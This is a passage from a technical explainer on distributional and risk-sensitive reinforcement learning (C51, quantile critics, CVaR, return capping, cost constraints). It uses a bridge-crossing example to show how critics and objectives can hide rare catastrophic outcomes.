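4. Adjust the network with cross-entropy so that its probabilities approach the ones just computed.

For example, suppose the next state has an even chance of returning 0 or 2, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. The new returns are 1 and 2.8. The atom at 2.8 receives a probability of 0.5. The return of 1 lies halfway between the atoms at 0.8 and 1.2, so each receives 0.25. The mean is still 1.9.

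On the bridge, the second step moves −1000 to −10. The mean becomes 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10 = 0.989, and the agent crosses. C51, like the other standard distributional agents, chooses actions by the mean and uses the rest of the distribution only for training. Bellemare and colleagues left other ways of choosing actions to future work.

C51's limit applies to returns, so it also hides disasters that build up slowly. A leak that gives a reward of −1 per step for 1,000 steps has a discounted return of about −100 at γ = 0.99. Clipping each reward to ±1 does not change that return, but C51 stores −10 for any such leak that lasts 11 steps or more. Bellemare and colleagues chose the range from preliminary experiments on five games. They acknowledge that it makes all returns beyond either end equivalent, and report that a similar limit on DQN's values made its scores much worse in most games.

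A wider range corrects the mean. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) proves that a categorical critic such as C51 learns expected returns exactly if its atoms span all the returns that can occur. With 51 atoms from −1,000 to 1,000, the bridge's mean is −0.001 again. But the atoms are now 40 apart, so the critic represents the detour's return as a 98.75 per cent chance of 0 and a 1.25 per cent chance of 40. This gives the correct mean of 0.5, but it also gives a standard deviation of 4.4 to a route that has no risk.

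### QR-DQN and the number of quantiles

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed the arrangement. Their agent, QR-DQN, learns N returns that each have a fixed probability of 1/N. No range has to be set in advance, because the returns can move anywhere. The i-th return estimates the quantile at level

τ = (2i − 1)/(2N)

which is the value that a fraction τ of returns fall below. Each estimate trains with its own quantile loss. If u is the target minus the estimate, the loss is τu when u is positive and (1 − τ)|u| when it is negative. At τ = 0.5 this is half the absolute error, so the estimate is the median. At lower levels, targets below the estimate pull harder than those above it.

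QR-DQN has 200 quantiles, so its lowest level is 0.0025. At that level, a fall pushes the estimate down 399 times as hard as a safe crossing pushes it up, but there are 999 safe crossings for every fall. The lowest estimate therefore settles at +1, as do the other 199, and the agent values the bridge at 1. Training has worked as intended, since Dabney and colleagues show that estimates at these levels give the closest match to the true distribution, measured by the area between the two cumulative curves. Moving one estimate to −1000 would put the chance of a fall at 0.005, which is further from the true 0.001 than 0 is.

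With 1,000 quantiles, a fall lowers the lowest estimate 1,999 times as much as a safe crossing raises it. That estimate settles at −1000, the rest stay at +1, and the mean is (999 − 1000)/1000 = −0.001. N quantiles round the probability of a disaster to the nearest multiple of 1/N, so a probability below 1/(2N) is rounded to zero. Rounding can also exaggerate a risk. With 200 quantiles, a fall with probability 0.003 counts as 0.005, and the bridge's value is about −4 instead of about −2.

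Dabney and colleagues note that more quantiles let the agent distinguish rarer events, but they chose 200 by comparing game scores. Some newer agents use far fewer. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) adds distributional critics with 25 quantiles to soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for controlling robots. Such a critic would not record any disaster with a probability below 2 per cent. The policy again uses only the mean.

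### What the quantile Huber loss adds

The quantile loss has a sharp corner at zero, which Dabney and colleagues suspected might hold back a neural network. They therefore also tried the quantile Huber loss:

|τ − 1{u < 0}| × L(u)

L is the Huber loss with threshold κ, and 1{u < 0} equals 1 when the target is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. With κ = 1, the agent's mean score on 57 Atari games was 915 per cent of human level, compared with 881 per cent for the plain quantile loss.

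In the bridge example, the quantile Huber loss lowers the estimates slightly. With 200 quantiles and κ = 1, the lowest estimate settles at 0.60, the next at 0.87, and the average at 0.994. These estimates reflect that some outcome is below +1 but not how far below, since a penalty of a million would give the same numbers. With 1,000 quantiles, the average is −0.006, close to the true mean.

*A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (Malekzadeh, Plataniotis and colleagues, 2024) notes that designers often choose κ by rule of thumb or trial and error. The paper derives a version of the loss whose threshold depends on the estimated noise. It presents this version's greater robustness to outliers as an advantage, but that robustness is a drawback if the outliers are falls from a bridge.

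### IQN's random quantiles

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced implicit quantile networks (IQN), which take a level τ as an extra input and output the quantile at that level, instead of using a fixed set of levels. Training draws random levels for both the estimates and the targets, and applies the quantile Huber loss to every pair. Without the fixed limit of 1/(2N), the network can in principle describe a disaster of any probability.

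But the agent chooses actions by averaging the quantiles at only 32 random levels. Suppose the network has learned the bridge's quantiles perfectly, with −1000 for levels below 0.001 and +1 above. About 97 per cent of the time, none of the 32 levels is below 0.001, so the average is 1 and the agent crosses. Otherwise, the average is usually about −30. Dabney and colleagues found informally that the number of levels made little difference to Atari scores, but on the bridge the agent would need thousands to choose reliably.

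The sudden drop at 0.001 is also difficult to learn, because the network receives τ as a set of 64 cosine waves, and even the fastest changes by only about 2 per cent between τ = 0 and τ = 0.001. The later layers would have to turn that difference into a jump of 1,001.

### Expectiles

Rowland and colleagues tried different statistics, called expectiles. An expectile minimises a squared error that has weight τ for returns above the estimate and 1 − τ for those below it. At τ = 0.5 it is the mean, and at lower values of τ it lies closer to the worst outcomes. An expectile depends on how far away those outcomes are, unlike a quantile. The bridge's expectile at τ = 0.01 is about −89, and it would be about −90,000 if the penalty were a million.

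The Atari agent ER-DQN learns 11 expectiles and chooses actions by the middle one, which is the mean. Averaging the expectiles, as QR-DQN does with its quantiles, would give the wrong value. For the bridge, 200 expectiles at QR-DQN's levels average about −4.5.

| Critic | Value of the bridge | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| C51, atoms from −10 to 10 | 0.989 | bridge |
| C51, atoms from −1,000 to 1,000 | −0.001 | detour |
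| 200 quantiles | 1 | bridge |
| 200 quantiles, Huber with κ = 1 | 0.994 | bridge |
| 1,000 quantiles | −0.001 | detour |
| 1,000 quantiles, Huber with κ = 1 | −0.006 | detour |
| Middle expectile | −0.001 | detour |

Rowland and colleagues also compared the methods on a choice between two actions. The first has a mean reward of 1 with a long tail of high rewards, and the second has a mean of 0.85 with a long tail of low ones. A categorical critic with atoms at 0, 1 and 2 cuts off both tails, so it values the first action at about 0.86 and the second at about 1.01, and picks the worse one. Their quantile critic missed part of each tail and also picked the worse action, while their expectile critic picked the better one.

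### Why bootstrapped estimates drift

The table is for a critic trained on actual returns. In a longer task, the critic bootstraps, building its targets from its own estimates for the next state, so anything missing from those estimates is also missing from the targets.

Suppose an agent must cross 1,000 planks, each of which breaks with probability 0.001. Falling gives a reward of −1,000, reaching the far end gives +1, and there is no discounting. A critic with 200 quantiles rounds the risk of the last plank to zero, so all its estimates there are +1. At the plank before it, the critic combines a new risk of 0.001 with a next state it estimates to be safe, and again rounds the risk to zero. The same happens at every earlier plank, so the critic's value at the start is +1, although the true chance of falling is 63 per cent and the true mean is about −632. A critic with 1,000 quantiles does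 better, but its estimate of the chance of falling stops rising at about one half.

A set of statistics avoids this problem if it is what Rowland and colleagues call Bellman closed, meaning that the reward, the discount factor and the same statistics for the next states are enough to calculate it exactly. The mean is Bellman closed on its own, and so are the mean and variance together. Rowland and colleagues prove that, among statistics that are averages of some function of the return, the only finite Bellman closed sets are equivalent to the moments up to some power, which are the averages of the return, its square, its cube and so on. C51's statistics are therefore not Bellman closed, and a separate counterexample shows that quantiles aren't either.

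Moments give little information about the shape of a tail unless many of them are known. For example, the bridge has almost the same mean and standard deviation (about 31.6) as a fair coin flip with a reward of either 31.6 or −31.6.

More quantiles reduce the average error, but the error in an individual quantile can stay large. In one of Rowland and colleagues' examples, a state leads to two others with almost equal probability. One nearly always pays 1 and the other nearly always pays −1, but each has a small chance of paying 0. The true median at the start is 0. A quantile critic misses the rare zeros, which leaves slightly more than half the probability on −1, so it learns a median of −γ. However many quantiles the critic uses, the same error occurs in a version of the task where zeros are rare enough.

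Expectiles drift for a different reason when the method treats its estimates for the next state as possible returns, as an early version did. For a fair coin flip with a return of 1 or −1, the expectiles at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are −0.8, 0 and 0.8. If the critic treats these three numbers as equally likely returns, the outer expectiles are ±0.58 one step earlier and ±0.42 the step before that, and the predicted spread soon shrinks to almost nothing.

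Rowland and colleagues prevent the collapse by finding a set of returns whose expectiles match the learned ones and using those returns as targets. For the coin, those returns could be 1 and −1. The standard quantile Huber method also wrongly treats its learned values as returns, even though a value such as 0.60 on the bridge never occurs as a return. The same correction greatly reduced this method's errors on a chain of 15 states.

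### When quantiles estimate the mean better

Quantile critics can still estimate an ordinary mean better than ordinary TD learning does. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared a critic that averages 128 quantiles with ordinary TD learning on nine small problems, without neural networks. After 1,000 updates, the quantile critic had the smaller error in most of the problems with random transitions or skewed random rewards. Its advantage was large when the rewards had infinite variance. In a fully deterministic problem, ordinary TD learning was far better.

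The quantile critic does well with noisy rewards because no single reward can move an estimate by more than the learning rate. In exchange, the average of the quantiles may settle away from the true mean. If all rewards lie between R_min and R_max, Rowland and colleagues prove that the error with m quantiles is at most

(R_max − R_min) / (2m(1 − γ)²)

For a single bridge crossing, where no later rewards count and γ can be 0, just over 1,000 quantiles are enough to guarantee an error below 0.5. With the same rewards and γ = 0.99, the same guarantee requires about ten million.

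Rowland and colleagues say that a few dozen quantiles are usually enough, and in their main tests 16 did about as well as 128. But the tails in those tests were easier to handle than the bridge's. The infinite-variance rewards were symmetric, so the quantiles' errors on the two sides cancelled. The skewed rewards came from an exponential distribution, where the average of 128 quantiles falls short of the mean by only about 0.3 per cent. Rowland and colleagues also built a problem in which the average of a few quantiles is far from the mean, and a critic with too few quantiles did badly on it at every learning rate.

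Small updates also make a rare disaster slow to learn, even with enough quantiles. With 1,000 quantiles and a learning rate of 0.1, each safe crossing raises the lowest estimate by 0.00005 and each fall lowers it by about 0.1. A thousand crossings include one fall on average, so they lower the estimate by about 0.05. The estimate has to reach about −500 before the agent prefers the detour, which takes around ten million crossings and 10,000 falls.

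### How accurate trained critics are

The largest check of individual predictions is in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026). Prasad trained 33 agents on simplified Atari games, using QR-DQN, C51 and IQN. He looked for states where the critic predicted a risk trade-off between its two best actions, meaning that neither was better at every quantile. He then restarted the game from those states 2,000 times for each action and compared the actual returns with the predictions.

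Among the 2 per cent of states with the largest predicted trade-offs, the restarts refuted between 40 and 95 per cent of the predictions, depending on the agent and game, and confirmed none. Randomly shuffling QR-DQN's predictions between states barely changed the refutation rate, which was 81 per cent with shuffling and 79 per cent without. In some Breakout states, the agent had already lost the ball and every restart gave the same return, but the critic still predicted a wide spread.

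Prasad also tested whether the critics could identify the action with the better average over its worst tenth of returns. In the Breakout states with the largest predicted trade-offs, QR-DQN chose correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for choosing by the mean. In Seaquest, the corresponding figures were 34 and 63 per cent. Averaging five critics helped somewhat, but most of the largest predicted trade-offs were still wrong.

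The same test confirmed 97 per cent of the predicted trade-offs in a corridor where the agent repeatedly chose between a sure reward and a fair gamble with the same mean. The poor results in the games were therefore not due to an insensitive test. They mostly show critics predicting risks that do not exist. The corridor results do not show whether these critics would miss a rare disaster, because the gambles were even bets. The QR-DQN agents had 51 quantiles, too few to represent anything rarer than about 1 in 100, and 2,000 restarts would contain only about two falls from the bridge.

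Large errors also appear in simulated control. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares critics' predictions with real returns on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The IQN critic's predictions were about twice as spread out as the returns, and their mean was 74 points too low. Their central 80 per cent range contained only 5 per cent of the real returns. When the error in the mean was corrected, the range contained 97 per cent, so it was too wide.

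Such tests are difficult partly because the policy keeps changing while the critic learns. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by training C51, IQN and several newer critics on one frozen policy. It scores each critic by the overall distance between its predictions and observed returns. This score can reveal that a critic has missed a disaster only if one occurred in the observed runs. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that there is also little theory on how much learned quantiles vary from one sample of data to another.

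A critic with a small overall error can still have a much larger error in the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves that if a critic's quantiles have a root mean squared error of δ, its average over the worst fraction ε of outcomes is off by at most δ/√ε. This limit is about three times δ for the worst tenth of outcomes and about 32 times δ for the worst thousandth. The bridge example reaches the limit. A critic that predicts +1 at every level has δ ≈ 31.7, and its average over the worst thousandth is off by 1,001. The paper's method uses a quantile critic to train the policy, but sets the strength of the safety penalty from the costs of recent episodes, so errors in the critic do not affect the penalty's strength.

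### Distributional critics trained on clipped rewards

C51 and QR-DQN follow DQN's training procedure on Atari, including its clipped rewards, so their distributions describe returns computed from clipped rewards. These distributions can still show that an action may end the game early, because the agent then loses its future rewards. In Space Invaders, Bellemare and colleagues found that C51 gave a substantial probability to a return of 0 for three actions that would lose the game, and almost none for the safe ones.

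With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, a critic with 1,000 quantiles would learn that the bridge has a one-in-a-thousand chance of −1. A designer who knew that −1 meant a fall could replace it with −1000 and recover the true mean. This works only if nothing else produces the same clipped reward, so it would fail in Space Fortress, where clipping also turned the reward for firing a missile into −1.

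Clipping can move the disaster out of the tail. Suppose one run contains ten penalties of 2 points and another contains a single loss of 1,000. Clipping changes their returns from −20 and −1,000 to −10 and −1. The critic's lowest quantiles then describe the run with the small penalties, and the disaster ranks among the better outcomes.

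## Risk-sensitive objectives and cost limits

Distributional critics estimate risk, but the standard agents built on them still choose actions by mean return. A designer who wants a more cautious agent can change the objective to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would give them. The designer can also track disasters with a separate cost signal and set a limit on it.

The simplest risk measure, value at risk (VaR), is a quantile. VaR at level α is the smallest return z for which the chance of getting z or less is at least α. At 1 per cent the bridge's VaR is +1, because falls are rarer than that, and at 0.1 per cent it is −1000. VaR does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are. It can also miss a risk when each part is measured separately. At a level of 0.15 per cent, one crossing has a VaR of +1, but two crossings in a row have a VaR of −999, because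 the chance of at least one fall is about 0.2 per cent.

CVaR averages the outcomes in the worst fraction α, so it depends on their size. In the worst 1 per cent of crossings, a tenth are falls and the rest are safe. The CVaR at 1 per cent is therefore 0.1 × (−1000) + 0.9 × 1 = −99.1.

Entropic risk uses the whole distribution:

−(1/β) ln E[e^(−βZ)]

Z is the return, and β > 0 sets the degree of caution. The exponential grows rapidly as the return gets worse, so bad outcomes dominate the average. The result is close to the mean return when β is near zero and approaches the worst possible return as β becomes very large. The bridge's value is −0.72 at β = 0.001 and −314 at β = 0.01.

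None of these measures can restore a size that reward clipping has removed:

| CVaR level | Bridge, real rewards | Bridge, rewards clipped to ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | −0.001 | 0.998 |
| 10% | −9.01 | 0.98 |
| 1% | −99.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.4% | −249 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | −1000 | −1 |

With clipped rewards, an agent that maximises CVaR at 1 per cent still crosses the bridge, because crossing has a CVaR of 0.8 and the detour only 0.5. It takes the detour only at levels below 0.4 per cent. Even then, its choice depends on how often −1 occurs, not on the real damage, so it would also refuse a bridge where a fall really did lose only 1 point. With entropic risk, the clipped agent takes the detour only if β exceeds about 4.5.

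### Risk aversion and robustness

Risk-averse objectives such as CVaR give extreme bad outcomes more weight, whereas robust estimators, such as those using a Huber loss, reduce their influence. CVaR at 1 per cent raises a fall's weight from 0.001 to 0.1, so the agent takes the detour if the penalty for a fall is above 4. An agent that maximises the mean takes it only if the penalty is above 499.

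"Robust" also has a second meaning. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that maximising CVaR is equivalent to a robust optimisation problem in which an adversary changes the probabilities and the agent maximises the resulting mean. At level α, the adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α. At 1 per cent, it can raise the chance of a fall from 0.001 to 0.1, which again gives a mean of −99.1. A policy that is robust in this sense is especially careful about falls, which a robust estimator largely ignores.

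Risk aversion also magnifies false readings. On the safe bridge with the faulty sensor, the CVaR at 1 per cent is still −99.1.

### Caps from above and from below

Limiting returns doesn't always hide disasters. It depends on which end the limit cuts off, as another formula for CVaR shows:

CVaR = max over c of { c − E[(c − Z)₊] / α }

Here (c − Z)₊ is the amount by which the return falls short of c, or zero if it doesn't. Raising c by a small amount adds that amount to the first term. It also increases the shortfall of every outcome below c, which lowers the total by P(Z < c)/α times that amount. The expression therefore rises until a fraction α of outcomes lies below c, so the best c is the VaR. On the bridge, c = 1 gives 1 − (0.001 × 1001)/0.01 = −99.1.

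The shortfall (c − Z)₊ equals c − min(Z, c). Substituting this gives

E[min(Z, c)] / α − c(1 − α) / α

For a fixed c, the second term is the same for every policy, so the agent can ignore it and maximise E[min(Z, c)], the average return with returns above c reduced to c. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if c is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximises this capped average also has the best CVaR.

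In the bridge example, the detour is the best policy for CVaR at 1 per cent, and its VaR is 0.5. Capping returns at 0.5 lowers the bridge's average to 0.999 × 0.5 − 0.001 × 1000 = −0.5005, so the agent takes the detour. A floor of −1 instead raises the bridge's average to 0.998, so the agent crosses. If the penalty for a fall were a million points, the capped average would drop to about −1,000, but the average with the floor would stay at 0.998. Ordinary reward clipping applies both a cap and a floor, and the floor keeps the agent from learning how bad a fall is.

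An upper cap can still be set at the wrong level. Suppose a fall loses only 3 points. The bridge's CVaR at 1 per cent is then 0.6, so crossing is the better policy and the right cap is 1. With the cap still at 0.5, the bridge averages 0.4965 and the agent takes the detour, which is too cautious. The designer can't calculate the right cap without knowing the best policy.

### Training on the worst episodes

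The usual way to maximise CVaR is a policy gradient. An ordinary policy gradient makes actions more or less likely according to the returns that followed them. The CVaR version runs N episodes, finds their α-quantile q, and uses only the episodes at or below it:

(1/αN) × sum over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q of (Rᵢ − q) ∇ log π(actions in episode i)

Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and the last factor is the direction to move the policy's weights to make that episode's actions more likely. Since Rᵢ − q is never positive, the update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each return fell below the quantile q.

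At a level of 5 per cent, this discards 95 per cent of episodes, and Greenberg and colleagues describe the loss of efficiency as a factor of 1/α. Suppose an agent at the river makes 1,000 decisions per batch, crosses on half of them and uses a level of 1 per cent. The quantile is then 0.5, the detour's reward. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of the 500 crossings ends in a fall, in which case no return lies below the quantile and the whole gradient is zero. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) addresses the shortage of extreme losses by extrapolating the tail from less extreme ones.

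The missing data can also include the behaviour the agent needs to learn, which Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. In their guarded maze, the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. A short path passes a spot where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard takes a random number of points, 32 on average. The guard takes an average of 6.4 points over all episodes on that path, but about 76 in the worst 5 per cent. A longer path avoids the guard and has a better CVaR.

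During training with the standard CVaR gradient, up to half of the episodes in a batch took the long path, but the agent never learned from them because none were among the worst 5 per cent. In most batches, the worst episodes had all wandered without reaching the guard or the target. Each had a return of exactly −32, and the gradient vanished because the returns were identical.

Greenberg and colleagues show that this state is very hard to leave. If the worst 25 per cent of returns are identical, the risk level is 5 per cent and each batch has 400 episodes, the probability that training escapes within a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the worst 5 per cent of a large batch almost certainly lies within the identical returns.

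The remedy has two parts. Training starts at a level of 100 per cent, where the objective is the ordinary mean, and gradually lowers the level to the target. A sampler also learns which conditions lead to bad returns and generates them more often, for example by making the guard appear more frequently. In the maze, the agent found the long path only when both parts were used. With gradual lowering alone it took the short path, and with the sampler alone it failed to notice the long one.

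Another test of the method used a driving simulation in which the car in front brakes hard in about 4 per cent of episodes. The method reduced the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of episodes by 28 per cent. The standard CVaR method did worse on this measure than an agent trained on the mean. The sampler needs some control over training conditions, which usually means using a simulator.

Greenberg and colleagues also clip the weight their method gives each episode, keeping it between 1/5 and 5 for stability. When the sampler makes a condition more common, each episode with that condition should count for proportionally less. If the sampler made falls 50 times as common, each fall should have a weight of 1/50, but the limit raises it to 1/5. Each fall then counts ten times as much as it should, so this clip makes the agent more cautious about falls instead of hiding them.

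### Tests of return capping

Capping returns is another way to avoid blindness to success, because every episode stays in the training data and an episode that reaches the target still scores better than one that wanders around. Mead and colleagues train with PPO on the capped returns. After each batch, they move the cap part of the way towards the batch's VaR, but never below a chosen minimum, which is often slightly higher than the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

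The cap applies to the running total of rewards. Suppose the cap is 5 and the rewards are 4, 3 and −10. The running totals are 4, 7 and −3, which become 4, 5 and −3 after capping. The agent trains on the changes in the capped total, which are 4, 1 and −8 and add up to the correct final total of −3. Clipping each reward separately, as in the household tasks, does not preserve the total.

Mead and colleagues made the guarded maze harder by removing the limit on step penalties. That limit had acted as a floor on losses and made a policy that never reached the target look better than the short path. All six training runs with return capping found the long, safe path. A version of PPO that used only the worst 5 per cent of episodes found it in two of six runs, and the standard CVaR gradient never learned to reach the target. In a simpler version of the maze, the PPO variant was also reliable but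 took about twice as many steps as return capping.

The results were similar in a betting game. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80 per cent chance of winning. Betting everything each time maximises the average return, but it ends in ruin about three times in four. Agents trained with the standard CVaR gradient learned to bet almost nothing, while return capping found a policy with a better average over the worst 20 per cent of games. In a route-planning task with random delays, return capping and the PPO variant did about equally well, except that in two of the variant's eight runs the agent never learned to reach the goal.

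In both mazes, setting the minimum cap to the theoretically correct value led agents to settle on the short path, because they found it first and stopped exploring. A lower minimum worked better. In a moon-landing simulation, the minimum based on doing nothing was unreliable, so Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of an agent trained to maximize the mean return. Training that agent took 400,000 extra steps.

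None of these tasks has a disaster as rare as a fall from the bridge. The guard appears in a fifth of episodes, and the CVaR levels are 5 or 20 per cent. The tests show that capping from above makes CVaR training more efficient and more reliable. Even with this cap, a fall would enter training at −1000, with the instability that clipping normally prevents, and the agent would still have to experience one.

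Training on the mean can also lose rare successes, as Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. Once a policy rarely produces a good output, it rarely learns from it. For rewards between 0 and 1, their method maximises the average log-probability of exceeding a threshold, taken over all thresholds. In a group of attempts, those that exceed a given threshold share the credit for it equally. With rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, the best attempt gets a weight of 0.85 and the others get 0.05 each, so a reward 5 times as large gets 17 times the weight. Policies trained this way learned to solve mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01 per cent, where training on the mean failed.

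This objective would be a poor choice for the river. If we rescale the rewards to between 0 and 1, the policy that maximises it crosses the bridge about half the time, because a policy that always takes the detour can never earn more than the detour's reward. The objective suits tasks where someone can generate many attempts and keep only the best, but an agent can't undo a fall from the bridge.

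### Applying the same level twice

CVaR has another difficulty when decisions come in sequence. Suppose the rope frays on one crossing in ten, and a frayed rope leads to a fall with probability 0.01. The agent can turn back if the rope frays, but this time turning back gives a reward of −20. Before setting out, it compares two plans by their CVaR at 10 per cent. If it always turns back when the rope frays, the worst tenth of crossings all return −20. If it always goes on, the worst tenth averages −9.01, so going on is the better plan.

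When the rope frays, the agent applies the 10 per cent level again. Going on now has a CVaR of −99.1, while turning back still has one of −20, so the agent abandons its plan and turns back, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Its preference changes because the 10 per cent level now covers fewer crossings. Under the plan of turning back, the worst tenth of crossings included every one with a frayed rope. Once the rope has frayed, the level covers only the worst tenth of those.

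One solution is to fix c at the start and have the agent maximise the expected value of min(Z, c) throughout. With c = 1, going on from the frayed rope is worth −9.01, as planned. This is static CVaR, the version that Mead and colleagues use. It requires the agent to keep track of the rewards it has already collected, because two agents in the same place may need to act differently if one has collected far more than c and the other less.

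Dynamic CVaR instead applies the level again at every step. The agent can then plan by working backwards and will stick to its plan, but the levels multiply, so three successive applications of 10 per cent can amount to the worst thousandth of outcomes. Mead and colleagues note that dynamic CVaR is hard to interpret and can be too cautious or too optimistic. Entropic risk avoids the conflict if rewards are not discounted. With β = 0.01, the state with the frayed rope has a value of −540 when the agent must go on. Combining this with the other nine crossings in ten gives −314 at the start, the same as a one-step calculation.

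Static CVaR can miss a disaster in a run that otherwise goes well. If c is 500 and the agent has already collected 2,000 points, it can lose 1,000 and still have more than 500, so its capped return doesn't change. If the 1,000 points stand for an injury, earlier gains should not cancel it out.

### Limits on a separate cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. At each step the agent receives a reward and a cost, and it maximises the expected return while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit d. A common method turns this into a single objective,

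expected return − λ(expected cost − d)

and adjusts the multiplier λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(observed cost − d))

The step size is η. When the cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and the agent becomes more careful. When the cost is below it, λ falls towards zero.

Suppose a safe crossing gives a reward of 1, a fall gives 0, and each fall has a cost of 1. Always crossing has an expected cost of 0.001. With a limit of 0.01, the agent may cross every time. With a limit of 0.0001, it may cross one time in ten, and λ is 499, where the bridge and the detour are equally good. This equals the break-even penalty for the bridge, but it doesn't depend on how bad a fall is. If each fall did a million points of damage but still had a cost of 1, λ would still be 499 and the agent would still cross one time in ten.

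A 0/1 cost counts disasters but doesn't measure how much damage each one does. The count stays correct even if the agent's rewards are clipped to ±1, because reward clipping doesn't change the cost. To account for the size of the damage, the designer has to make the cost proportional to it or set a stricter limit for worse events.

The scale of the cost also affects how quickly λ adjusts. With η = 0.01, a limit of 0.0001 and an agent that always crosses, λ rises by an average of 0.000009 per update and takes about 55 million updates to reach 499. Multiplying both the cost and the limit by 1,000 reduces the average number of updates needed to about 55, but each fall then causes a large jump in λ.

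Keswani and colleagues argue that a limit on the expected cost can mask rare, catastrophic failures, so they instead limit the cost's CVaR, its average over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. For a rare disaster like the fall, this is equivalent to a tighter limit on the expected cost. If the cost is zero except in an event with probability below ε, its CVaR is the expected cost divided by ε. Their main experiments use the worst half of outcomes, which for a rare fall has the same effect as halving the limit on the expected cost.

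Their critic learns the distribution of costs with a quantile Huber loss and estimates the CVaR from 32 quantile levels chosen at random from the worse half of the distribution. As with IQN, so few levels would usually miss the fall from the bridge, although the average over many policy updates would be about right. The method had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 simulated control tasks, and computing the CVaR over a smaller share of the worst outcomes, down to the worst fifth, reduced costs further. Those tasks allow a total cost of 25 per episode, so they mostly test frequent, minor violations. In a driving simulator, each collision or departure from the road added a cost of 1, however serious. The limit was 0.1 per episode, and no method met it.

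### No catastrophes but worse returns

A method can prevent the events its designer calls catastrophic and still have a worse tail of returns. This happened in a simulation in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026). Five agents defend a company network against an intruder for 500 steps. They can restore a compromised machine, which temporarily takes it offline, or block traffic between parts of the network. Each restoration has a cost of 1, with a limit of 50 per episode. Two other limits apply to firewall changes and to restorations made without visible evidence of an attack.

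The constrained method adjusts a multiplier for each cost and blocks costly actions once their budget runs out. Silva counts an episode as catastrophic if the average alert level exceeds a fixed threshold.

| Method | Mean return | Mean of worst 10% | Catastrophic episodes | Restorations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0% | 0 |
| Random actions | −5,149 | −6,737 | 10.7% | 426 |
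| No cost limits | −3,979 | −5,864 | 3.5% | 355 |
| Training on the worst 10% | −5,131 | −6,509 | 9.0% | 430 |
| Cost limits | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0% | 15.5 |
| Cost limits and a tail term | −8,144 | −11,074 | 0.3% | 48 |

The method with cost limits had no catastrophic episodes, but its average return was lower than the average over the worst tenth of episodes without limits. A designer would choose a different method depending on which measure they used, because the catastrophe count records only whether alerts passed a threshold, while the return adds up every loss during the episode.

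Silva argues that a policy that exceeds the restoration limit in every episode, as all the unconstrained learners did, is unfit for use whatever its return. The cost limits solved that problem, since the constrained method exceeded the restoration limit in only 0.3 per cent of episodes. The results are weaker evidence that the constrained method defends well, because doing nothing also avoided every catastrophic episode, never restored a machine, and had better returns both on average and in the worst tenth of episodes.

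Training only on the worst tenth of episodes led to more catastrophic episodes and a worse tail than training without cost limits. Silva suggests that 100 episodes were too few for it to work. The method in the last row has several parts, including a term meant to emphasise bad episodes, but the published formula subtracts that term from the ordinary advantage. If the code does the same, the reward signal from the worst episode in each batch of eight counts for 10 per cent less than it would without the term, which is closer to a robust estimator than to risk aversion.

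The constrained method had no catastrophes in 600 episodes. A catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring per episode would have a 55 per cent chance of not appearing in that many.

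## Disasters too rare to appear in training

Raw rewards and squared error don't help an agent that has never experienced a disaster. It takes about 4,600 bridge crossings to have a 99 per cent chance of at least one fall. But if the agent has seen two or fewer falls after that many crossings, its average for the bridge is still above the detour's 0.5. This happens in 16 per cent of runs, and reducing that risk to about 1 per cent takes nearly 20,000 crossings.

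The remedies for this scarcity change which experiences the agent trains on, or estimate the tail from milder losses.

### Forgetting a disaster

Once an agent learns to avoid a disaster, the disaster becomes even rarer in its training data. DQN trains on a memory of its last million steps. Suppose an agent with such a memory has learned to take the detour but explores by picking a route at random 1 per cent of the time. It then crosses the bridge on 0.5 per cent of its decisions, so its memory holds about 5,000 crossings and five falls. About 12 per cent of the time, chance will leave two falls or fewer in the memory. The stored crossings then average more than 0.5, and the agent returns to the bridge until it has fallen often enough to relearn the danger.

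In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first released in 2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues argue that a larger memory would not solve this. A good policy rarely visits dangerous states, so they make up a shrinking share of the training data, and a neural network can lose what it learned about them as it adjusts to everything else. The group showed this with a simple game in which the player stands on a hill and steps left or right. Each step gives a higher reward the further right the player is, but past the right-hand edge the player falls off and the episode ends. A DQN agent quickly learned to avoid the edge, but after further training it always moved right.

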